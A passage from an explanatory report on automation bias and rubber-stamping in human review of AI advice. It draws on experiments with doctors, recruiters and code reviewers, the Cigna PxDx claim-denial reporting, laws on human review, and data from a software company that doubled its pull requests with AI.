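Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer, unaided accuracy did not get significantly worse, so the recordings had not simply become harder. Many of these participants gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Their final answers on the last ten recordings were 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable,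 and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

The participants' confidence in their own unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Given what they had heard about its accuracy, this was a reasonable mistake. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that the two make unrelated errors. The classification is either normal or abnormal, so when they disagree exactly one of them is right:

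- The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases.
- The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2% of cases.

A doctor with those beliefs should defer to the AI in every disagreement, since the AI would be right in six out of seven. But if the AI's true accuracy is 60%, the AI alone is right in 12% of cases and the doctor alone in 32%, so the doctor is right in almost three out of four disagreements. The doctor can't tell from a single disagreement which situation applies. The number of disagreements would show it over enough recordings, but in ten the doctor should expect about two in the first situation and four in the second, a difference that is easy to put down to a bad day. The procedure also gave participants no feedback on which answers were correct.

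### Less effort as the tool gets better

A more reliable tool gives people less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a recruiter who must accept or reject a candidate. The recruiter works out from an AI score how likely the candidate is to be good, then either decides on that basis or studies the application properly. Studying always reveals the right answer but takes effort C, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. It is worth doing only if the score leaves enough doubt, meaning the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C.

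A more accurate AI leaves fewer candidates in that range. In Dell'Acqua's formulas, when half the candidates are good and C is 0.1, a recruiter with an AI that would be right 75% of the time by itself decides 20% of cases from the score alone and gets 1.0% of all cases wrong. With an AI that would be right 85% of the time, the recruiter decides 51% from the score alone and gets 1.6% wrong. The recruiter makes no errors with a useless AI, because they study every application, or with a perfect AI, because its scores are always right.

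A better AI leaves the share of escaped errors unchanged in Lijo's model but can raise it in Dell'Acqua's, because Lijo's reviewer reduces checking gradually, while Dell'Acqua's recruiter studies an application either fully or not at all. The recruiter in the example is still better off with the better AI, since the effort saved is worth more to them than the accuracy lost, but an employer who cares only about accuracy does not benefit.

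Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged candidates' mathematical ability from 44 applications for a software job. The applications drew on an international survey that had measured this ability, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three versions, which HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* lists as about 75%, 85% and 99% accurate. The recruiters knew which version they had. Those with the 85% version spent less time on each application than those with the 75% version, accepted the AI's choice more readily, and were less accurate.

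The loss of accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the weaker AI, 74.4% with the stronger one and 72.3% with none. The weaker AI's advantage was clearer on a measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence, but even there it was only narrowly statistically significant. One group had also read that its tool performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had read that its tool performed "well" and made "some". Either the wording or the stated accuracy could have changed how recruiters behaved. Collins is more inclined to believe the results on time and effort, which seems right.

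### Reliance that grows with use

Reviewers may check advice less after accepting it many times without trouble. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

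Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These are some of the largest effects in the field, but the study could not establish that the ten correct suggestions caused them, because every radiologist saw those ten first. A test of that would show the same wrong suggestion early to some radiologists and late to others.

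Other experiments suggest that using an AI can also make people more discerning. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment got better at working with the weaker AI over time. In the heart-sound experiment, trust in the AI fell as its advice got worse, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale by the time every recommendation was wrong. Of the four mechanisms, growing reliance has the least direct support in these experiments.

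### Do people trust AI too much or too little?

Collins draws the opposite lesson from the recruiter experiment, arguing that recruiters with the stronger AI overrode it too often. They were right 74.4% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment relied too little on AI. They had incentives to classify statements correctly as true or false. GPT-4o gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true, so about 90% of the statements it rated 90% likely were true. When the AI was confident, participants who saw its assessment were right less often than the AI alone. Confident assessments reduced people's effort, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts, but this had little effect on the quality of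 their own judgments.

People might give AI too little weight because they doubt it or because they overrate their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by estimating how strongly participants responded to each source of information. They found that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's probabilities but too much to their own impressions.

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, or odds of 9 to 1. A participant has a hunch that it is false, and such hunches are right 70% of the time. If the hunch is independent evidence and true and false statements are equally common, the correct odds are 9 × (30/70), or about 3.9 to 1 in favour of true. But if the participant thinks such hunches are right 95% of the time, the odds become 9 × (5/95), or about 0.47 to 1, and they answer "false" despite fully believing the AI's estimate.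 Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7% of wrong answers to errors in combining the AI's estimate with the participant's own judgement.

In medicine, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) similarly describes physicians who often dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, yet accept wrong ones that fit what they already suspected. Confidence in one's own hypothesis can therefore cause both errors.

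Comparing people who have AI help with a person who simply obeys the AI makes the disagreement less puzzling.

| Experiment | Correct if the person always follows the AI | Correct by people with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters, weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Recruiters, stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% |
| Flight simulator | 88% | 88.7% |
| Heart sounds, first ten | 90% | 81% |
| Heart sounds, last ten | 0% | 58% |

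Participants in the heart-sound study relied too little on the AI when it was good and trusted it too much when it was bad. After the AI deteriorated, they did better than it did, but from the second set of ten onwards they did worse than people working without it.

The dispute also comes partly from what researchers count. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a reviewer accepts six of its ten wrong answers and rejects 14 of its 90 right ones. If researchers look only at the wrong answers, they will find that the reviewer accepts 60% of them, which sounds like far too much trust. If they score all the cases, they will find 20 mistakes, twice as many as the AI makes alone, which sounds like too little trust. Both findings are correct, and a general warning to trust the AI less would lead the reviewer to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones.

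### Stakes, expertise, the cost of checking and the error rate

Low stakes may be one reason reviewers accept wrong advice. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and each completed survey in the teacher experiment earned a charity €0.50. But when Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this appeared only in a later analysis, and it may be that careful pilots are the ones who feel accountable.

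Expertise doesn't give consistent protection either. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters benefited from the weaker AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when both used the higher-quality AI. Experts may be both better at spotting bad advice and more willing to overrule good advice, in which case whether their expertise helps depends on how good the AI is.

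Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared 37 studies of AI tools that help people analyse and interpret data. They found contradictory results on automation bias, even among studies of domain experts whose tools did a similar share of the work. They attribute many of the field's contradictions to poorly described tasks, study settings that lack the normal context of the work, and too few tests with the tools' intended users. Most experiments leave out, for example, the patient records and colleagues that a radiologist can consult when reading scans in a hospital.

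The effort needed to check advice should matter too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. But people can still accept wrong advice when checking is easy. The Greek teachers only had to count to four, while the students in the flight simulator had to take their eyes off a moving target to look at the gauges.

The experiments differ most clearly in how often the AI was wrong and whether its errors looked different from its correct answers. Advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms, in half of the cases diagnosed by the physicians given flawed advice, and in half of the heart-sound recordings overall. Error rates this high let researchers study wrong advice without thousands of cases, but they are a poor guide to how much harm a tool does in ordinary use.

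In those three experiments, wrong advice also looked much like right advice. Agarwal's participants, by contrast, saw a probability for each statement, so many of the AI's mistakes came with a visible sign of doubt. A later trial with 72 physicians suggests that such signs help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three of six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating based on the judgments of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations. Both groups had the same training, cases and flawed advice, so the lower scores were at least partly due to the lack of a sign showing which advice to doubt.

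## Rubber-stamping when cases outnumber the time to read them

Participants in most of these experiments had time to question the AI's advice. Many workplace reviewers don't, because AI has multiplied their cases while the number of reviewers has stayed the same.

Take an office with eight reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews, or 2,880 minutes in all. If 240 cases arrive each day, each case gets 12 minutes. If AI triples the number to 720, each gets four. Suppose that one case in ten contains an error, and that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, as in the worked example of Lijo's model. The same detection curve then gives these results:

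| Per day | 240 cases | 720 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | 12 | 4 |
| Share of errors found | 91% | 55% |
| Cases with an error | 24 | 72 |
| Errors found | 21.8 | 39.6 |
| Errors missed | 2.2 | 32.4 |

The office decides three times as many cases and misses about 15 times as many errors. The reviewers now find nearly twice as many errors, so a manager who counts only corrections will see an improvement.

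A more accurate AI only partly offsets the loss of reading time. If its error rate fell to a third as the volume tripled, reviewers would still receive 24 errors a day, but with four minutes per case they would miss 11 of them instead of two. If opening the file and recording the decision take two minutes, tripling the volume cuts the time left for checking each case from ten minutes to two, and the share of errors found from 86% to 33%.

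Hiring more reviewers could easily save more than it costs. In Lijo's example, where a missed error creates 600 minutes of later work, the best checking time was 12.3 minutes. A reviewer who stops after four minutes could save almost 5 minutes of later work, on average, by checking for one more. But an employer has little reason to pay for that extra minute if customers or patients bear the consequences of missed errors.

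*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes the end point of this process, when cases arrive far faster than people can verify them. Approval is still formally required, but reviewers rely on proxy signals instead of understanding the case. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving work without checking it closely enough for its contents to affect the decision. The detection curve suggests that review gets worse gradually, since even 30 seconds of checking would find about 10% of errors. But a reviewer who has only 30 seconds may decide that opening the file is pointless.

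Hiring more reviewers may not keep up with submissions for long where anyone can submit work. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, shows that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays a shortfall by only ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Growth can also be much more abrupt. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The argument is weaker for a hospital or any other institution that controls its own caseload.

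### What hurried people do with AI advice

The arithmetic assumes that hurried reviewers check cases the same way as before, but for less time. They might also rely more on the AI.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a figure laboratories need before they run genetic tests. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working detection system that did very well on about half the images and made errors of varying size on the rest.

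| Average distance from the true percentage | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| With AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Experts with the AI and only ten seconds did slightly better on average than experts with no AI and no time limit. The AI also seemed to reduce the effect of the time limit, but that could be due to chance.

Rosbach and colleagues then looked for correct judgments that wrong AI advice had overturned. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Experts gave up a correct judgment in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. The 280 include images on which the AI was right, so the rate was higher among cases where it could mislead anyone. The final estimates in the overturned cases were off by 27.8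 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 such cases in each condition, the researchers did not test whether that difference was more than chance.

Hurried experts moved further towards the AI's estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). At those averages, an expert who estimated 20% and saw 40% from the AI would settle on about 31% instead of 30%. This small shift may have been sensible, since the experts' own estimates got worse when they had to hurry. Their confidence barely changed, however. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team that appears to use the same judgments, gives an average confidence of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

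Time pressure had a larger effect on people without expertise. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked 316 people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time. Some participants had a timer with a recommended time of 60 seconds per patient, and others had no timer.

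| | Accuracy without → with timer | Bad recommendations followed | Seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | – | 86 → 44 |
| AI's answer shown first | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 |

When people saw the AI's answer first, the timer nearly doubled their speed and made them follow many more bad recommendations. Their accuracy fell by only three points, presumably because they also followed more good recommendations. Accuracy here includes half marks for a medicine that would work but was not the best.

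In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between shifts with and without a timer. There was no significant rise in the share of bad recommendations they followed when timed. However, people who had already worked with the timer stayed fast without it, which made the two kinds of shift harder to compare. If office reviewers do the same, a busy month could leave them still rushing in the quiet month that follows.

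Other studies of time pressure also have conflicting results. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people slightly less accurate and worse at telling when to follow the AI's advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people predicting students' performance had more trouble moving away from the AI's answer when time was short. But Rosbach and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people relied on automation less under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues describe another, by Cao and colleagues, in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less.

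Some of this conflict probably comes from whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Changing an answer takes effort, so people who run out of time are likely to keep the first one they had, whether it was the AI's or their own. The alien experiment fits this explanation. With the timer, the share of bad recommendations that people followed rose 18 percentage points when they saw the AI's answer first and 8 points when they gave their own first.

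Whether relying more on an AI does harm depends on how reliable the AI is. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that people searching for targets from a simulated drone depended more on an automated aid when they were in a hurry. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, who lost accuracy by overruling a good AI, might also have done better with less time. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) found that the benefit of time pressure was smaller when targets were easy to find, perhaps because people needed the aid less.

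None of these experiments reproduces a growing backlog. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' deadlines depend on how many specimens arrive, not on a countdown for each one. A reviewer with a backlog can skim the easy cases and save time for the hard ones, which might make volume less harmful than a countdown. But a backlog lasts for months, while these experiments lasted only a few short sessions.

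### Patent examiners with less time per application

The US Patent Office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application, and it cuts that allowance by roughly 10% to 15% with each step up the pay scale. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using data on more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012.

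Promoted examiners also have more experience, which could change their decisions. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of time from that of experience because promotions do not arrive at fixed intervals, and some bring a pay rise without reducing the time allowed. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within a technical group, so senior examiners do not generally receive better ones.

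They found that halving the time raised the share of applications granted by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness. Those rejections take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several older documents to show that the invention was an obvious next step.

Frakes and Wasserman found that after promotions cut examiners' time, the inventors those examiners approved less often obtained patents in Europe and Japan as well, where the standards are similar but the offices spend more on each application. If the foreign offices' decisions are a fair guide, this suggests that the additional patents were weaker, and that hurried examiners had not simply stopped making needless objections.

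Examiners spent an average of 19 hours on an application, far more than four minutes, but even that could be too little because they had to search the published technology of a whole field. Reviewers with a large time allowance may still not have enough, because the time they need depends on how long errors take to find.

Having less time made the examiners more likely to grant patents, as well as more erratic in their decisions. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot state a reason for rejecting it has to approve it. Approval also takes less time to write up than even a poor rejection. Reviewers who are short of time will probably favour whichever decision takes less work, which in some jobs is a refusal.

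### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna is one of the largest American health insurers. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied payment on more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The documents describe a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments that it accepted for particular illnesses, and a computer flagged claims that did not match the list. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

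At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would have taken 20,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 80 doctors for six hours every working day of those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's development, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors. Cigna instead sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, and one doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months.

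Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without question because a proper review cost more than the bill. Signing denials in batches made it cheap to refuse such claims. In 2014 the company added a test for nerve damage to the list, after estimating that it would then deny over 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so even if every appeal against a wrong denial succeeded, the company would learn about few of its mistakes.

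Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, did appeal when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

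Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and pointed out that patients had already received the care. Former Cigna doctors confirmed to ProPublica that the company used the system to reject claims quickly.

The average of 1.2 seconds does not show how many denials were wrong. Most may have been right if the list was medically sound. But no one can read a medical file in that time, so the doctor's signature could not have depended on its contents. PxDx, as described, is a matching system rather than a modern AI model. But the same pressures would apply if a better model produced the flags, and reviewers would have more reason to trust it.

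Policyholders sued Cigna in 2023. A federal court in California dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At least some plaintiffs may argue that Cigna breached its duties to them and competed unfairly, given that Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). In its formal answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". In October 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent 3 million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). The court has yet to decide whether the denials were lawful.

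### What the law requires of the person who signs

When Cigna's doctors signed the denials, many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds. California's regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and Maryland's law on employer health plans requires company doctors to be objective and flexible in each case. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply. If the former employees' account is right, Cigna's doctors signed each denial without exercising medical judgment, despite these rules.

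California passed a more specific law, Senate Bill 1120, in 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Signing a batch of unopened files would clearly break this rule. A doctor who opened each file and glanced at it would be much harder to challenge, because the law doesn't specify how long a review should take or how many a doctor may do in a day.

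Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and override it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so their effect on reviewers is not yet known.

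Awareness may not be enough, since training did not reduce omission errors in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's research or protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed advice. Naito raises a more basic objection, that Article 14 and similar rules assume reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise whatever they approve. Even a well-trained reviewer with full authority to override the AI finds few errors in 30 seconds.

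The Cigna case shows that a requirement for human review can fail, but not how often this happens. A rule is more likely to ensure that cases are properly examined if a regulator can tell from an organisation's records when they haven't been.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

Average time per case is the easiest sign of rubber-stamping to obtain. An inspector can divide the hours reviewers worked by the number of decisions they made, without monitoring anyone's screen. If the result is less than the time needed to read a typical file, most files went unread. A longer average is only weak evidence that reviewers read them. Decisions with nearly identical timestamps point to batch signing, and in code review a long run of approvals without comment may be a similar warning.

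When the number of cases changes, the share that reviewers correct can show whether they are checking less carefully. In the office with eight reviewers, corrections fall from 9.1% of cases to 5.5% as the workload triples, although the AI makes errors at the same rate as before. If an office hasn't changed its AI or the kind of case it handles, reduced scrutiny is the more likely reason for such a fall, though a manager might take it as proof that the AI had improved. Successful appeals can also expose careless decisions, such as the wrongful rejection of a patient, but only if people appeal, and someone who gets an undeserved patent has no reason to.

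Planted errors are a more direct test. An employer mixes cases with known mistakes in with ordinary ones and counts how many the reviewers catch, much as the physician trials did with deliberately flawed recommendations. Someone who approves everything unread will catch none. Even ten planted errors can help distinguish careful reviewers from hurried ones. A reviewer who finds 91% of errors has a 94% chance of catching at least eight of the ten, while one who finds 55% has only a 10% chance.

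The planted errors have to be about as hard to find as real ones, and someone has to remove them before they affect a patient or customer. The employer also has to plant them sparingly, because a reviewer who sees many may catch a larger share of them than of the rare real errors in an ordinary week.

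## Code review when AI writes most of the code

Software teams document almost every review, so their records show in unusual detail what happens when work arrives faster than people can check it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI now writes at least 75% of their new code, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

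A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the proposed change as a pull request for colleagues to read. A reviewer comments on particular lines, the author revises them, and the reviewer approves or rejects the result. The author then merges the approved change into the program.

### Finding defects and spreading knowledge

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual aims of code review: finding defects, suggesting improvements, and helping team members learn how the whole program works by reading each other's changes. That knowledge matters when something breaks and the person who wrote the code has left the company. One engineer told the researchers that review was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

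Code reviewers mostly find problems that make code harder to maintain, such as misleading documentation or clumsy structure. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which 77% of the problems that reviewers identified were of this kind. The other 23% were faults in what the program did.

AI reviewers can take over some of this work, but they concentrate on the code itself. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements, while people also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. Code also tended to grow longer and more complex when developers adopted an AI's suggestion than when they adopted a person's. An AI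 comment may teach the developer who wrote the code something, but an AI review doesn't give the team a second person who knows the code.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month and did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

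He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. They didn't compare users with non-users because early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers. To remove the effect of months that were busy for everyone, they subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. The method assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as these coworkers. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. A developer who started using AI and decided to work harder in the same month would still distort the result.

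The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with use. The study's main estimate is that AI had increased output by 46% by April 2026, and that company-wide trends explain the rest of the doubling. The size of the effect is uncertain because one of the study's alternative methods gave a result that could be due to chance. Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

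Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The table gives the share of pull requests that received each kind of review. Its last column multiplies those shares by the growth in volume to show roughly how many pull requests fell in each category for every 100 the company used to handle.

| | Share of pull requests | Number, per 100 before |
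|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39% → 21% | 39 → 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50% → 47% | 50 → 146 |
| No human review | 11% → 32% | 11 → 99 |
| AI review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19% → 84% | 19 → 260 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share with a comment nearly halved. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment doubled. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the records do not show how many of the 146 went through unread. But it seems that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and that most of the extra pull requests did not get it.

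In the imaginary office with eight reviewers, tripling the workload cut the time for each case to a third. This company instead kept detailed review for some changes and dropped it for others, which could do much less harm if it chose the right changes to review in detail.

Developers whose changes received a detailed review waited longer for them to be finished. Before the surge, 90% of these pull requests were finished within about 63 hours of work starting on them. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped human comment. Anyone looking only at the overall figure would have wrongly concluded that the review delays were over.

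### Did the lost scrutiny matter?

When a merged change causes problems, developers can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas they should have become more common if less human review had let many more faulty changes through.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week of an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the code than after a change AI didn't write. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there. Bad code would explain the extra fixes but not the extra features, so these developers were probably busier.

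Much of the lost scrutiny may have been unnecessary. Before the mandate, about 61% of pull requests already went through without a written comment from a person, and automatic tests and AI reviewers can catch many of the problems that people used to point out. In Lijo's model, checking wastes time once errors are rare or minor enough. A company that had been reviewing trivial changes out of habit would lose little by stopping. If reviewers had been preventing many serious failures, some should have surfaced in the ten months after the mandate.

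The objection to this is that reverts are a very coarse measure of harm. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. When fewer people have read the code, fewer can trace the fault. AI also makes repairs quick to write, so developers may now patch a faulty change that they would once have undone. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and developers revert a fifth of those, so the revert rate is 1%. If the faulty share rises to 6% and developers revert only a sixth of them, the rate is still 1%.

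There is a hint of this in the company's records. By April 2026, AI use had multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by an estimated 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. Some of the increase may also be an artefact of sorting pull requests largely by title, because AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

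He and colleagues conclude that their evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out problems that develop more slowly. A blind audit of a random sample of the changes that skipped human review would reveal more.

Counting reverts cannot measure how much knowledge a team has lost. The team has no reason to revert code that works, even if nobody on the team understands it, and the problem may appear only when someone needs to change that code in a hurry.

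### AI-written changes compared like for like

He and colleagues found that reviewers were still scrutinizing AI-written code, although the company-wide figures might suggest otherwise. The study compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. They were just as likely to get a human review and needed no more rounds of revision than the others.

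The two findings are compatible. The large volume of changes reduced review of all code, whether written by people or AI. When a person did review an AI-written change, there was slightly more to discuss. Zhong and colleagues found something similar in open-source projects, where human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on code written by people.

The 20% refers to elapsed time, which may not reflect time spent reading, since a reviewer may leave a confusing change until the next day. The comparison also relies on the company's own labels for AI-written work. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried that label, which left few others to compare them with. The AI-written ones may also have been harder in ways their length doesn't capture.

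### Starting from an AI's review

At this company AI reviewers commented on most changes, often before or instead of a person. Tufano and colleagues tested what an AI review does to the person who reads it. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, including logic bugs, duplicated code and documentation that didn't match the program. Twenty-nine developers then carried out 72 reviews under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

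- The reviewer started from nothing.
- The reviewer started from a review by GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments.
- The reviewer started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves but told the reviewer that it was automatic, to imitate a much better tool.

| | No AI | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
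| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments reported about 50% more problems than those working alone, but found no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the additional ones that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and the additional ones from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. GPT-4 mostly added minor points and missed bugs such as one that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user asked for base 16.

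GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers working alone found half. If the developers who were given GPT-4's review had searched just as hard themselves, and their finds were independent of GPT-4's, the combined total would have been 1 − (0.58 × 0.50), or 71%. A realistic figure is lower, because some problems are easy for both to spot. But these developers ended up at 50%, so they added very little to GPT-4's review. They mostly commented on the lines it had already marked, whereas developers working alone looked more widely across the code. This looks like the omission errors in the flight-simulator experiment.

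The differences in time could be due to chance, and the researchers had to discard 13 faulty timings, but nothing in the results suggests that AI saved time. Even reviewers with the complete list had to read each comment and check it against the code. They rightly kept almost all of it, but the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed if something had been missing.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own. This would not save time, but it would add a second, independent search.

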